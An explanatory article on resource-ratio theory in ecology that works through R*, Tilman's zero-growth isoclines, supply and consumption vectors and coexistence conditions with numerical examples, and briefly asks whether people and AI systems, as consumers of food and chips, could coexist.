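# Resource-ratio theory: when two competitors can share two limiting resources, and whether people and AI systems could

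## Why competitors for one resource exclude each other, and what a second resource changes

Ecologists use resource-ratio theory to predict whether two populations competing for the same resources will persist together or one will drive the other out. For two resources, they need to know how much of each resource each population requires, how much it takes, and how much the environment supplies. David Tilman, an ecologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the theory its usual form around 1980, after experiments on freshwater algae.

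In this theory, a consumer is any population that grows by using up resources. Tilman (1980), in *Resources*, counts something as a resource if the population consumes it and if more of it makes the population grow faster, at least over some range. Nitrate in lake water is therefore a resource for algae, but warmth is not, because algae may grow faster in warm water without using the warmth up. Organisms need many resources, but often only one of them holds growth back at a given moment. Ecologists call this the limiting resource, meaning that more of it would raise the consumer's growth rate under present conditions. For example, a diatom, an alga with a silica shell, does not grow faster with extra silicate while it is short of phosphate.

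### Exclusion in test tubes and as a principle

Darwin doubted that anyone could explain even a single case of one species beating another. The Russian biologist G. F. Gause thought that experiments on very simple organisms could provide an explanation. His book *The Struggle for Existence* (1934) describes two ways of growing a mixed population of protozoa in a tube. In one, the experimenter adds no food after the start, and the animals divide up a fixed stock until it runs out or their wastes accumulate. In the other, the experimenter renews the medium at fixed intervals, which keeps the food supply constant and lets the competition continue for as many generations as the experimenter wants. Gause considered the renewed tube closer to nature, where sunlight keeps arriving. It is also the situation that resource-ratio theory describes.

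His best-known results come from growing three species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in tubes of bacteria and yeast. Each species' population levelled off when grown alone. Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* shows that *P. caudatum* died out when grown with *P. aurelia* but survived alongside *P. bursaria*. Bacteria floating in the liquid were the main food of both *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum*, but *P. bursaria* ate mostly yeast.

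Ecologists generalized results like these into the competitive exclusion principle, which *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) states as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations that do not interbreed live in the same place and get what they need in the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the other eventually disappears. Hardin compares them to two bank depositors, one earning 2 percent interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to holdings. The confiscations don't change the ratio between the accounts, but the interest does, so the second depositor eventually ends up with everything. If the two start with equal shares and interest is paid yearly, the second depositor would need about 47,000 years to have a hundred times as much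 as the first.

Hardin admitted that no observation could count against the principle. If two similar species go on living together, an ecologist who believes it will conclude that they must differ in some way nobody has noticed yet. He compared the principle to Newton's first law, which nobody can test apart from the rest of mechanics. That is a reasonable defence of keeping the principle, but an ecologist still can't use it to predict which species will win. Thomas Park spent more than a decade putting two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, as Hardin reports, but under some fixed conditions it was not always the same one.

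### Describing competition and explaining it

The mathematics available to Gause came from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked in the 1920s. For two consumers with numbers N1 and N2, their competition equations are usually written:

dN1/dt = r1·N1·(1 − (N1 + α·N2)/K1)

dN2/dt = r2·N2·(1 − (N2 + β·N1)/K2)

Here r is the rate at which an uncrowded population multiplies, and K is its carrying capacity, the number at which it levels off when alone. The coefficient α measures how much each individual of consumer 2 holds back consumer 1, and β measures the reverse effect. Both consumers persist if α is below K1/K2 and β is below K2/K1. If both inequalities are reversed, the outcome depends on the starting numbers, and whichever consumer is established first keeps the other out (a priority effect). If only one is reversed, the same consumer wins whatever the starting numbers.

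These equations do not include resources. An α of 0.8 could stand for shared food, shade or poison without changing the algebra. Ecologists have usually had to estimate the coefficients by growing the two species together and fitting the curves, by which time they have already seen which species is winning. Hsu, Cheng and Hubbell (1981), in *Exploitative Competition of Microorganisms for Two Complementary Nutrients in Continuous Cultures*, regard this as a serious loss of predictive value. Tilman makes the same complaint and gives the example of Gause, who had to rely on intuition to judge how inhibitory substances would affect competition between two yeasts. Tilman still accepts the equations as a valid description of competition at steady state, although they leave out its causes.

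The alternative is to model the resource itself. Hsu and colleagues concede that such models are usually less general and harder to analyse. But they allow an ecologist to measure each species growing alone and predict the outcome before the species compete. This largely addresses Hardin's problem, because the prediction can be proved wrong.

### The break-even level, R*

A resource model starts from two rates, both measured per head per day. The growth rate is how much a population adds at a given level of the resource, and the loss rate is how much it loses to death, predators or the current. Microbiologists control both with a vessel called a chemostat. Fresh medium flows in at a steady rate and the same volume flows out, carrying cells with it, so the flow rate sets the loss rate.

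Growth rises with the resource, but only up to a point. For microbes the usual description is the Monod curve, after the French biologist Jacques Monod:

growth = μmax·R/(k + R)

R is the amount of the resource available, and μmax is the consumer's maximum growth rate. k is the resource level at which the consumer grows at half that rate, so a consumer with a small k grows well even when the resource is scarce. Tilman reports that the experiments available by 1980 fitted this curve or one of a few similar ones.

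A population holds steady when growth equals losses. Writing m for the loss rate and solving for R gives the break-even level:

μmax·R/(k + R) = m

μmax·R = m·k + m·R

R* = m·k/(μmax − m)

Ecologists pronounce R* "R-star". Hsu and colleagues write the same formula with the letter J and call the quantity the subsistence concentration, which is arguably a better name. The population grows when the resource concentration is above R* and shrinks when it is below. If losses equal or exceed μmax, there is no break-even level, and the population dies out however much of the resource is available.

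Take two consumers, A and B, that can both grow at up to 1 per day and both lose 0.25 per day. They differ only in k, which is 3 for A and 12 for B, in whatever units the resource comes in. For A, R* = 0.25 × 3/0.75 = 1. For B, R* = 0.25 × 12/0.75 = 4. Net growth, meaning growth minus losses, then looks like this:

| Resource level R | Net growth of A, per day | Net growth of B, per day |
|---|---|---|
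| 1 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 2 | +0.15 | −0.11 |
| 4 | +0.32 | 0 |
| 12 | +0.55 | +0.25 |

Suppose B is alone in the habitat. It multiplies until it has drawn the resource down to 4, where its population stops growing. Then a few individuals of A arrive. At a level of 4, they double roughly every two days, and as their numbers rise they pull the resource below 4, where B can no longer replace its losses. A keeps growing until the level reaches 1. At that level, B would shrink to about half a percent of its former numbers in a month. A also wins if it arrives first, because B cannot grow when the resource is already at 1. The two populations cannot both hold steady, since the resource would have to be at 1 and 4 at once.

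Adding a few newcomers to a settled population has become a standard way to study coexistence. Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, describe it as the analysis of invasion growth rates, which tests whether each species can increase from rarity while the others are at steady state. Here, A can increase from rarity when B is at steady state, but B can't do the same against A.

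A consumer with a higher maximum growth rate can still lose. A third consumer with B's k of 12 but a maximum growth rate of 2 per day would outgrow A whenever the resource was above 6, but A would eventually exclude it because its R* is about 1.7, which is higher than A's. The amount of resource that goes into each new individual affects how many of A the supply can support, but not whether A wins, because it isn't in the formula for R*. Loss rates do affect R*. Doubling them to 0.5 per day raises A's break-even level to 3 and B's to 12, so a habitat whose resource never gets above 2 could then support neither.

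The rule that the consumer with the lowest R* wins assumes a steady supply of the resource. Hsu and colleagues note that two consumers can sometimes persist on one resource, with numbers that rise and fall, when the resource arrives in pulses, as it may with the seasons, or is itself a living prey species that reproduces. The rule also assumes, as Tilman states openly, that consumers affect one another only by using up the resource.

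Gause's tubes may well have violated that second condition. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia* but that *P. aurelia* tolerated waste products better. Which species had the advantage therefore depended on whether using food quickly or tolerating waste mattered more. The tubes are good evidence that close competitors exclude each other, but much weaker evidence that the food level alone determined which species won.

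### A second resource

When consumers compete for one limiting resource, the one that can reduce it to the lowest level excludes the others. With more limiting factors, more consumers can coexist. Clark and colleagues trace the general statement to the ecologist Simon Levin, who showed for a large class of models that the number of species stably coexisting at equilibrium cannot exceed the number of limiting factors. These factors can include predators as well as foods, and Levin warned that identifying them in practice would be "extremely difficult". Because his result sets only an upper limit, two resources allow two consumers to coexist but do not guarantee it.

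*P. caudatum* and *P. bursaria* are the easy case, because each had its own main food. A second resource can matter just as much when both consumers need both resources. Suppose A and B also require a second resource, for which their values of k are reversed: 12 for A and 3 for B. A can now get by on 1 unit of the first resource but needs 4 of the second, while B needs 4 of the first and only 1 of the second. A can therefore starve B of the first resource, and B can starve A of the second. Whether one excludes the other or they coexist depends on the supply of both resources and on how much of each the two consumers take, which dropped out of the calculation for one resource. If A had the lower R* for both resources, the second resource would not help B.

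### How the theory came to carry Tilman's name

Most parts of Tilman's theory came from earlier work. By 1972 Robert MacArthur was modelling competition through resources, and he warned that such models would have to be tailored to each species and would lose the generality of the older equations. At about the same time, David Rapport and Alan Covich brought ideas from microeconomics into ecology, and Tilman built on these ideas when he sorted resources into types. In 1975 León and Tumpson worked out when two consumers can coexist on two resources. They covered essential resources, where a consumer needs both, and perfectly substitutable resources, where either can sustain it alone. Tilman presents his conditions for coexistence as a generalisation of theirs.

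Tilman added a method that other ecologists could use. The main text of his 1980 paper needs only algebra and graphs, with the harder stability analysis in an appendix, and the same kind of diagram works for every type of resource he distinguishes. He also had data from competition experiments between two algae, which he had published in 1977. His 1982 book, *Resource Competition and Community Structure*, has one chapter on competition for a single resource and another on competition for two. It also develops all its theoretical arguments graphically and keeps formal mathematics to a minimum. Hsu, Cheng and Hubbell had meanwhile published a more complete mathematical treatment of two essential resources, but it appeared in an applied mathematics journal and consists largely of theorems. That difference in readership probably explains much of why ecologists write R* and not J.

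People live on food and water, and AI systems run on electricity and chips. The comparison with *P. caudatum* and *P. bursaria*, each with its own food, holds only if these two sets of resources are separate and AI systems count as consumers in the sense the theory requires.

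## How much of each resource a consumer needs

A consumer's requirement for one resource is a single number, R*, but its requirement for two is a line on a graph, because it may be able to hold steady on many combinations of them. Ecologists put the level of resource 1 on the horizontal axis and the level of resource 2 on the vertical axis, so each point represents one state of the habitat. At the point (2, 12), for instance, the habitat has 2 units of resource 1 and 12 units of resource 2 available.

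Tilman joins all the points at which a consumer reproduces at a given rate into a curve he calls a growth isocline. The most useful isocline is the zero net growth isocline (ZNGI), along which reproduction exactly balances losses. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (Cui, Marsland and Mehta, 2024) describes it as the line between the states in which a species declines and those in which it grows. The species declines on the side nearer the origin, where resources are scarcer.

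Very high levels of a resource can do harm. LibreTexts' *Resource competition* gives the examples of strong sunlight burning leaves and excess nitrogen damaging roots, and Tilman notes that isoclines for such resources may close into loops. The simplest version of the theory leaves this harm out. The theory counts something as a resource even if it matters only some of the time, so phosphate remains a resource for a diatom that is currently short of silicate.

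### The law of the minimum

The shape of the isocline depends on how the two resources combine. For plant nutrients, the traditional rule is Liebig's law of the minimum, which holds that only the scarcest nutrient, relative to what the plant needs, limits growth at any moment. Textbooks often illustrate it with a barrel whose staves have different lengths, which can hold water only up to the top of the shortest stave. Justus von Liebig made the law famous, but Tang and Riley (2021), in *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum*, trace it to Carl Sprengel, who proposed it in the 1820s as a guide to using fertilizer.

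Write f1(R1) for the growth rate that resource 1 would allow if resource 2 were unlimited, and f2(R2) for the reverse. The law is then:

growth = min[f1(R1), f2(R2)]

Economists call the same rule Leontief's production function. *Inhibition of bacterial growth by antibiotics* (2025) describes a product that takes n1 units of one input and n2 of another per unit. If R1 and R2 are the amounts of those inputs available, the smaller of R1/n1 and R2/n2 limits output.

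With the Monod curves of consumer A, whose k is 3 for resource 1 and 12 for resource 2, the law gives:

growth of A = min[R1/(3 + R1), R2/(12 + R2)]

At (1, 4) both terms equal A's loss rate of 0.25 per day, so A holds steady. Raising resource 2 from 4 to 20 while resource 1 stays at 1 lifts the second term to 0.63, but growth remains at 0.25 because the first term has not changed. A's isocline therefore runs straight up from (1, 4) and, by the same reasoning, straight to the right, forming an L.

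### Where the two isoclines cross

B's values of k are the reverse of A's, so its isocline is an L with its corner at (4, 1). The isoclines cross only at (4, 4), where the horizontal arm of A's, at R2 = 4, meets the vertical arm of B's, at R1 = 4. The table gives net growth at that point and four others.

| Levels (R1, R2) | Net growth of A, per day | Limiting resource for A | Net growth of B, per day | Limiting resource for B |
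|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | −0.05 | 2 | −0.05 | 1 |
| (2, 12) | +0.15 | 1 | −0.11 | 1 |
| (12, 2) | −0.11 | 2 | +0.15 | 2 |
| (4, 4) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (12, 12) | +0.25 | 2 | +0.25 | 1 |

At the crossing point, A has four times as much of resource 1 as it needs to keep its population steady, but just enough of resource 2. If resource 2 were unlimited, A could grow at 0.57 per day. Resource 2 therefore limits A, and by symmetry resource 1 limits B, so each consumer is limited by the resource for which it has the higher R*.

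Higher losses move an isocline outward, because the consumer has to reproduce faster to maintain its population, which takes more of both resources. If A lost 0.5 per day, its corner would move from (1, 4) to (3, 12). Both corners lie on a straight line from the origin, since A needs four times as much of resource 2 as of resource 1 whatever its growth rate. Tilman draws a line like this through the corners of all a consumer's growth isoclines, and the line bends if the required ratio changes with the growth rate. Above the line resource 1 is limiting, and below it resource 2 is. The point (4, 4) is below A's line and above B's, which has a slope of one quarter, so at that point resource 2 limits A and resource 1 limits B.

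If both consumers lost 0.5 per day, the crossing point would move out to (12, 12). Raising the losses of only one consumer can remove the crossing point. If A still loses 0.25 per day but a new predator raises B's losses to 0.6, B's corner moves to (18, 4.5) and its whole isocline lies outside A's. B can turn resources into growth as well as before, but it now needs more of both resources than A does.

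### Sharp and rounded corners

Tilman distinguishes two kinds of essential resource pairs, in which a consumer needs both resources. Noninteractive pairs follow the law of the minimum and give a zero-growth line with a sharp corner. Interactive pairs give a rounded corner, near which more of either resource speeds up growth, a situation biologists call colimitation.

Tilman chose the sharp corner for his theory because of two experiments with algae. When Droop grew a marine alga short of both vitamin B12 and phosphate, the minimum rule fitted the results better than his earlier proposal that the effects of two shortages multiply. Rhee found that the effects of phosphate and nitrate shortages did not combine in a freshwater green alga either.

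The evidence for sharp corners now looks weaker. Tang and Riley refitted Droop's data with the minimum rule and with two formulas that produce rounded corners, and all three fitted almost equally well. They also found that the minimum rule fitted poorly in experiments on three wetland plants grown in pots with different combinations of nitrogen and phosphorus, especially for the cattail *Typha*. Few researchers have measured how fast microbes grow across many combinations of two resources, but Held and Manhart (2024), in *Are microbes colimited by multiple resources?*, report that the existing measurements generally refute the minimum rule. *Law of the Minimum Paradoxes* (2009) describes a similar challenge from young trees, because light and other resources can limit their growth at the same time.

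Simulations suggest one reason why a cell might depart from the rule. In *Global Constraint Principle for Microbial Growth Law*, Yamagishi and Hatakeyama (2024) modelled the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*. Cutting its oxygen or ammonium did not affect growth when glucose was scarce but reduced it when glucose was plentiful, as Liebig would have expected. At intermediate glucose levels, the benefit of extra glucose fell in steps because the cell was also running short of protein, internal volume or membrane surface. They compare this to a barrel that widens in steps towards the top, so that each further rise in the water level takes more water.

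Some of the evidence for colimitation counts less against the minimum rule than it appears to. Held and Manhart collected 71 tests from seas, lakes, soils and other habitats, and 55 percent reported colimitation. But the experimenters had added nutrients to natural samples, which contain many species. At the point (4, 4), adding resource 1 would make B grow, and adding resource 2 would make A grow. An experimenter who measured only the total would conclude that both resources were limiting, even though A and B each follow the minimum rule exactly. The pot experiments have a different weakness, because they recorded the weight of the harvest, whereas an isocline depends on the growth rate. Held and Manhart compare harvest weight and growth rate to a car's range, which is limited by fuel, and its speed, which is limited by air intake or drag.

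In any case, rounding the corners changes the example very little. One of the formulas that Tang and Riley tested, the additive model, is:

growth = μmax/(1 + k1/R1 + k2/R2)

Under this formula, A would grow at only 0.14 per day at (1, 4), so it would decline there. It could still survive on just over 1 unit of resource 1 if resource 2 were very plentiful. The isoclines of A and B would cross at (5, 5), where a small increase in resource 2 would help A four times as much as the same increase in resource 1, and the reverse would be true for B. Tilman thought the difference between the two kinds of corner mattered little ecologically. Held and Manhart also find that populations behave broadly similarly under most of these formulas, although they cite one counterexample. The sharp corner is a reasonable simplification here, and it makes the arithmetic much easier.

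### When one resource can replace another

Many consumers can make up for a shortage of one resource with another. Tilman classifies pairs of resources by whether the consumer can still reproduce when one is missing entirely. If it needs some of both, the resources are essential and its isocline never touches either axis. If it can reproduce on either one alone, the resources are substitutable and its isocline reaches both axes.

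Hemi-essential resources fall between these cases. A plant-eating animal might survive on seeds alone but not on fruit alone, because many fruits lack an amino acid that it needs. Fruit still provides energy, so the animal needs fewer seeds when it also eats fruit. Its isocline touches the seed axis but not the fruit axis.

Substitutable resources come in four types, which differ in how well two resources support a consumer in combination. If a consumer's population can hold steady on 6 units of either food alone, and the foods are perfectly substitutable, it can also hold steady on 3 units of each, and the isocline is a straight line. Tilman thinks perfect substitutability is a reasonable assumption for different sugars eaten by *E. coli*, but he doubts that many foods meet it exactly.

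With complementary foods, the consumer needs less than 3 of each, and the isocline bows in towards the origin. Beans and rice are the standard example. Rice is low in the amino acid lysine, which beans supply, and beans are low in sulfur-containing amino acids, which rice supplies. People who eat certain beans together with rice can get 40 percent more usable protein than they would by eating the same foods separately.

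Antagonistic foods make the isocline bow outward, because the consumer needs more than 3 units of each. Tilman points to a seed-eating beetle. Two unusual amino acids had no significant effect on its growth when eaten separately, but they did when eaten together. A mixture of two seeds, each containing one of these compounds, might therefore be worse than either seed alone.

Switching is the extreme form of antagonism. The consumer uses only whichever food gives it the higher growth rate at the time, so the equation has a maximum where Liebig's law has a minimum:

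growth = max[f1(R1), f2(R2)]

The isocline is again a right angle, but its corner is at (6, 6) and its arms run back to the two axes. Individual bumblebees come close to this pattern when they concentrate on one kind of flower and switch to another as supplies change.

Most of these shapes can come from a single formula. Cui and colleagues describe essential resources with

growth = [(c1·R1)^n + (c2·R2)^n]^(1/n)

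where c1 and c2 measure how much a unit of each resource contributes, and n is below −1. As n falls towards minus infinity, the formula turns into the minimum rule. Positive values of n give the four substitutable types. The table applies it to a consumer that needs 6 units of either resource when the other is unlimited, for essential resources, or absent, for substitutable ones.

| n | Type of resources | Units of each needed in an equal mixture |
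|---|---|---|
| towards −∞ | essential, noninteractive | 6 |
| −2 | essential, interactive | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | complementary | 1.5 |
| 1 | perfectly substitutable | 3 |
| 2 | antagonistic | 4.2 |
| towards +∞ | switching | 6 |

A resource's type depends on what it is paired with. Many plants can get nitrogen from either nitrate or ammonium, so the two may be substitutable, but a plant that has either one still needs phosphate. The type also depends on the consumer's behaviour. Tilman gives sugars for *E. coli* as an example of perfect substitutes, but he cites bacteria that use up one sugar before starting on the next as an example of switching. Likewise, two equally nourishing foods become switching resources for an animal that finds them in separate patches and can feed in only one patch at a time.

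### A consumer that ignores one resource

A consumer may have no use at all for one of the two resources. Blumenthal and Mehta (2023), in *Geometry of ecological coexistence and niche differentiation*, write the isocline for perfectly substitutable resources as:

w1·c1·R1 + w2·c2·R2 = m

Here c is the consumer's preference for a resource, w is how much a unit of that resource contributes to growth, and m is the loss rate. The line meets the horizontal axis at m/(w1·c1) and the vertical axis at m/(w2·c2). As c2 gets smaller, the point on the vertical axis moves up and the line becomes steeper. When c2 reaches zero, the term for resource 2 disappears and the line is vertical at R1 = m/(w1·c1).

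Suppose consumer C needs as much of resource 1 as A does but makes no use of resource 2. C's isocline is the whole vertical line at R1 = 1, whereas A's follows that line only from R2 = 4 upward. C can grow at (2, 0), where A would die out. If consumer D uses only resource 2 and has an R* of 1 for it, its isocline is the horizontal line at R2 = 1. C's and D's isoclines cross at (1, 1), and each of these consumers can be limited only by the resource it uses.

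If people needed food but no chips, and AI systems needed chips but no food, a graph of food against chips would look like this, with a vertical isocline for people and a horizontal one for AI systems. But an isocline shows only what a consumer needs, so C could still use up resource 2, or spoil it for D, without growing any faster.

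## What the environment supplies and what one consumer takes

Consumer A's population can hold steady at any point on its L-shaped isocline. The point the habitat reaches depends on how quickly the environment replaces each resource and how much of each A takes.

### Renewal in proportion to the shortfall

Without any consumers, the two resources would build up to certain levels and stay there. Tilman calls the point that marks these levels, (S1, S2), the supply point. A habitat with a supply point of (12, 12) is rich in both resources, while one with a supply point of (12, 2) has little of the second. Consumers reduce the actual levels, and the environment then replaces part of what is missing. His rule for each resource is:

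supply rate = a·(S − R)

A resource renews at a rate of a(S − R), where R is its present level, S is the level it would reach without consumers, and a is the renewal rate. If S is 12 and a is 0.25 per day, the resource gains 3 units per day at a level of zero, 2 at a level of 4, and none at 12. Without consumers, the gap between R and S halves about every 2.8 days.

This is exactly what happens in a chemostat. Medium containing S units of the resource per litre flows in and liquid containing R units per litre flows out, so the vessel gains a·S and loses a·R, where a is the dilution rate. In *Competition for resources*, van Opheusden, Hemerik and colleagues (2015) explain that 1/a is the average time a nutrient stays in the vessel, which is four days here. They think the rule also suits a lake fed and drained by streams.

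Supply is highest when the resource is scarcest. The inflow to a chemostat is constant, so when consumers leave less of the resource in the water, less of it washes out unused. The outflow removes consumers at the same rate, so a equals the loss rate m, and both are 0.25 per day in this example.

On the graph, the supply vector is an arrow from the current resource levels towards the supply point. Its horizontal and vertical components are the supply rates of the two resources, so the arrow gets longer as the levels fall further below the supply point.

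### The ratio in which a consumer takes resources

Each new individual takes q1 units of resource 1 and q2 units of resource 2 to produce. These amounts are 1 and 3 for A, and 3 and 1 for B. The consumption vector is an arrow that points down and to the left, because consumption lowers both resource levels. Its slope is q2/q1, which is 3 for A and one third for B. Cui and colleagues use the broader term "impact vector", which also covers consumers that add a resource, such as plankton that take up phosphorus but release nitrogen.

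Tilman assumes that a consumer takes essential resources in the proportion it needs for growth. Taking more of one resource than that would not make the consumer grow faster at the time and might reduce its reproduction. He allows that the extra could be useful if supplies fluctuated or if taking it harmed a competitor.

He reads the required proportion off the line through the corners of the growth isoclines, which would give A a ratio of 1 to 4. Van Opheusden and colleagues object to equating the ratio a consumer takes with the ratio of its break-even levels. A break-even level is a concentration in the surroundings, whereas q is the amount used to make a new individual. An alga that is very good at capturing phosphate could have a low R* for it and still put a lot of phosphate into each cell. The example follows their view, and A's ratio of 1 to 3 is close but not equal to the ratio of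 its break-even levels.

### Where a single consumer settles

A's population holds steady only on its isocline, and the resource levels must hold steady too. A population of N replaces m·N individuals per day, so supply and consumption balance when:

a·(S1 − R1) = q1·m·N

a·(S2 − R2) = q2·m·N

Dividing the second equation by the first gives:

(S2 − R2)/(S1 − R1) = q2/q1

The resource levels must therefore lie on the line through the supply point that has the same slope as the consumption vector. They settle where this line meets the isocline. There, the supply vector and the population's total consumption are equal in size and opposite in direction.

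With a supply point of (12, 12), R1 = 12 − N and R2 = 12 − 3N, because a and m are equal and cancel out. Resource 2 reaches A's break-even level of 4 when N is 8/3, or about 2.67. Resource 1 is then at 9.33, far above the 1 unit that A needs. At this point the environment supplies 0.67 units of resource 1 and 2 units of resource 2 per day, and A takes the same amounts.

The table shows how a small population of A gets there.

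| Population of A | Levels left (R1, R2) | Net growth of A, per day | Resource 2 supplied, per day | Resource 2 taken, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | (12, 12) | +0.25 | 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 | (11, 9) | +0.18 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 2 | (10, 6) | +0.08 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 2.67 | (9.33, 4) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | (9, 3) | −0.05 | 2.25 | 1.80 |

While A's population is below 2.67, it takes resource 2 faster than the environment supplies it, so the level of resource 2 falls and A's growth slows. A population of 3 would shrink, and resource 2 would recover. The population and the resources can also oscillate before settling, as they did when van Opheusden and colleagues cut the renewal rates and the amounts taken per new consumer to a tenth in a simulation. They still settled at the same levels as before the cuts.

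B's requirements and consumption are the reverse of A's, so from (12, 12) it also grows to 2.67 but leaves (4, 9.33).

If the supply point moves from (12, 12) to (12, 8), A's population halves to 1.33, but resource 2 stays at 4. Resource 1 rises to 10.67 because fewer consumers are taking it. Raising S1 would not help A. With a supply point of (4, 20), A grows to 3 and leaves the resources at (1, 11), so resource 1 limits it there. With a supply point of (12, 3), A dies out because resource 2 never reaches 4. Doubling both renewal rates while m stays at 0.25 would double the population that (12, 12) supports, but A would still leave the resources at (9.33, 4).

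The same method works for substitutable resources, but the consumption vectors point in different directions. Tilman assumes that a consumer eats perfect substitutes in proportion to their abundance, so its consumption vector points at the origin. With a supply point of (12, 6), such a consumer will settle at (4, 2) if it can hold steady on any combination that adds up to 6 units. A switching consumer that needs 6 units of either resource would eat only resource 1 from a supply point of (12, 3) and settle at (6, 3). From (12, 12), it would alternate between the two until both were down to 6.

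### Using up a resource that is not limiting

At (9.33, 4), A would grow just as fast if resource 1 fell to 5. A has still reduced resource 1 from 12 to 9.33, because every new individual needs some of it. Gibbs, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Stability criteria for the consumption and exchange of essential resources* that a consumer can strongly affect others whose growth depends on a resource that does not limit its own. From a supply point of (6, 17), for instance, resource 2 would still limit A, but A would reduce resource 1 to 1.67. B could not maintain its population there, because it needs 4 units of resource 1.

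The size of this effect depends on the consumption ratio. If A took the resources in the 1 to 4 ratio that Tilman's assumption implies, it would grow to 2 from (12, 12) and leave (10, 4), which is not very different. A consumer that took resources in the ratio supplied would have a much larger effect. If A took equal amounts of both because the habitat supplied them equally, it would leave (4, 4).

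Some algae adjust their composition in roughly this way. *A New Approach to Homeostatic Regulation* describes a model of phytoplankton, or drifting algae, in which the nutrient ratio in slow-growing cells matches the supply ratio over a wide range, while the ratio in fast-growing cells varies much less. In chemostats, the nutrient ratio in the alga *Rhinomonas reticulata* also rose with the supplied ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus, though not linearly. Growth equals losses at steady state, so algae grow slowly where losses are low, and a fixed consumption ratio is probably least realistic there.

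### Unequal renewal rates

Tilman gives both resources the same renewal rate. That is natural in a chemostat, where a single current carries both, but rain can refill a soil with water much faster than weathering rock replaces its phosphate. If the two rates are a1 and a2, the line from the supply point has a different slope:

(S2 − R2)/(S1 − R1) = (a1/a2)·(q2/q1)

Suppose resource 1 renews at only 0.05 per day, a fifth of the rate for resource 2. The slope for A then falls from 3 to 0.6. From the same supply point of (12, 12), A grows to only 2.2 and leaves the resources at (1, 5.4), so resource 1 now limits A instead of resource 2.

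The supply vector points at the supply point only if both resources renew on the same time scale, as de Boer (2019) notes in *Tilman diagrams*. This is mainly a problem for the diagram, since an ecologist who knows the actual supply rates can still find where the consumer settles. But knowing how much of each resource an empty habitat would contain is not enough, because a large stock may refill slowly.

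### Living resources

Prey and pasture renew themselves by reproducing. Ecologists often describe this with logistic growth:

supply rate = r·R·(1 − R/K)

Here r is the resource's maximum growth rate and K is the level at which it stops growing. If r is 0.25 per day and K is 12, supply peaks at 0.75 units per day when the resource is at 6. At a level of 2, supply is 0.42 units per day, whereas the chemostat rule would give 2.5. Heavy consumption can therefore reduce the supply, and consumers can eat a living resource to extinction. Cui and colleagues note that this cannot happen to a resource with a constant inflow from outside.

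For two consumers and two resources, de Boer finds that replacing the chemostat rule with logistic growth changes little. The isoclines don't move, because they depend only on the consumers, and his test for a stable equilibrium keeps the same form.

Whether resources renew themselves or arrive from outside can matter much more in large communities. Rowland-Chandler, Goyal and Shou (2026), in *Resource supply dynamics control stability and chaos in complex ecosystems*, simulated many consumers of many substitutable resources. They varied how closely the amount a consumer took of each resource matched the growth it gained from it. As the match weakened, communities living on self-renewing resources went from steady levels to chaotic booms and busts, and eventually to numbers that could grow without limit. Communities with an outside supply stayed stable over a wider range and had no chaotic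 stage. Adding enough inflow to self-renewing resources also removed the chaos, because resources close to extinction became much less sensitive to consumption. Earlier studies had found that the type of supply made no difference, and Rowland-Chandler and colleagues suspect this was because those studies chose in advance which species and resources would survive.

Tilman assumes that the level of one resource does not change the supply of the other, but he warns that this may be wrong when the resources are organisms that interact. For example, if two grasses compete for the same soil, a grazer that eats mostly one of them leaves the other more room to grow. Eating one food then increases the supply of the other, which the rule a·(S − R) cannot represent.

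### Stocks that do not renew

Some supplies are not renewed as they are used. If neither resource renewed, a habitat that started at (12, 12) would contain only enough of resource 2 to make 4 units of new A. A's population would still stop growing when resource 2 fell to 4, but the remaining consumers would keep using the resource, and their numbers would fall to zero. Gause's protozoa were in this position in the tubes where he added no food.

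Models of human societies behave similarly. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) describes a model in which a society turns natural resources into economic capital. If nothing replenishes the resources, production rises and then falls along a symmetrical bell-shaped curve. Adding pollution to the model makes the decline steeper than the rise.

A society may also draw on both a renewable resource and a finite stock, as in the model Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026) present in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*. People in the model keep extracting the finite stock as long as any is left, so the population can hold steady above zero only when the stock is at zero. The size of that steady population depends on the regrowth of the renewable resource, how quickly people extract it and how much each person uses, but not on the size of the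 original stock. The model does not include recycling, which matters for reusable materials such as metals.

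## When two consumers coexist and when one excludes the other

With a supply point of (12, 12), A alone reduces the resources to (9.33, 4), and B alone reduces them to (4, 9.33). Each consumer leaves plenty of the resource that limits the other. A few individuals of B arriving at (9.33, 4) would grow at a rate of 0.19 per day, and A would grow at the same rate at (4, 9.33). Neither can exclude the other, so both persist.

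Tilman sets three conditions for two consumers to persist together at steady levels of two resources:

1. Their isoclines cross.
2. Each consumer, compared with the other, takes proportionately more of the resource that more limits its own growth.
3. The supply point lies between the two consumption vectors when both are extended backwards, up and to the right, from the crossing point.

These are still the textbook conditions. Cui and colleagues give them in almost the same form, as does Altieri (2025) in *Les Houches Lectures on Theoretical Ecology*.

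Two consumers can coexist only if their isoclines cross. If the isoclines do not cross, one lies entirely inside the other, nearer the origin. Suppose the inner one is A's. When A's population settles, the resource levels are on A's isocline, where B shrinks, but A can still grow at the levels where B's population settles. A therefore excludes B from every habitat in which A can live. This would happen if a predator raised B's losses to 0.6 per day. If the isoclines do cross, both populations could hold steady at the crossing point, which is (4, 4) for A and B. Supply and consumption determine whether the habitat reaches that point.

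### Which supply points can feed both consumers

The resource levels at (4, 4) must hold steady too, so the two populations together have to use each resource exactly as fast as the environment supplies it. Write NA and NB for the two populations, and q1A for the amount of resource 1 that goes into each new individual of A, with the other amounts labelled in the same way. The balance equations are:

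a·(S1 − R1) = m·(q1A·NA + q1B·NB)

a·(S2 − R2) = m·(q2A·NA + q2B·NB)

In the example a and m are both 0.25 and cancel out. Each new A takes 1 unit of resource 1 and 3 of resource 2, and each new B takes 3 and 1. At the crossing point the equations become:

S1 − 4 = NA + 3·NB

S2 − 4 = 3·NA + NB

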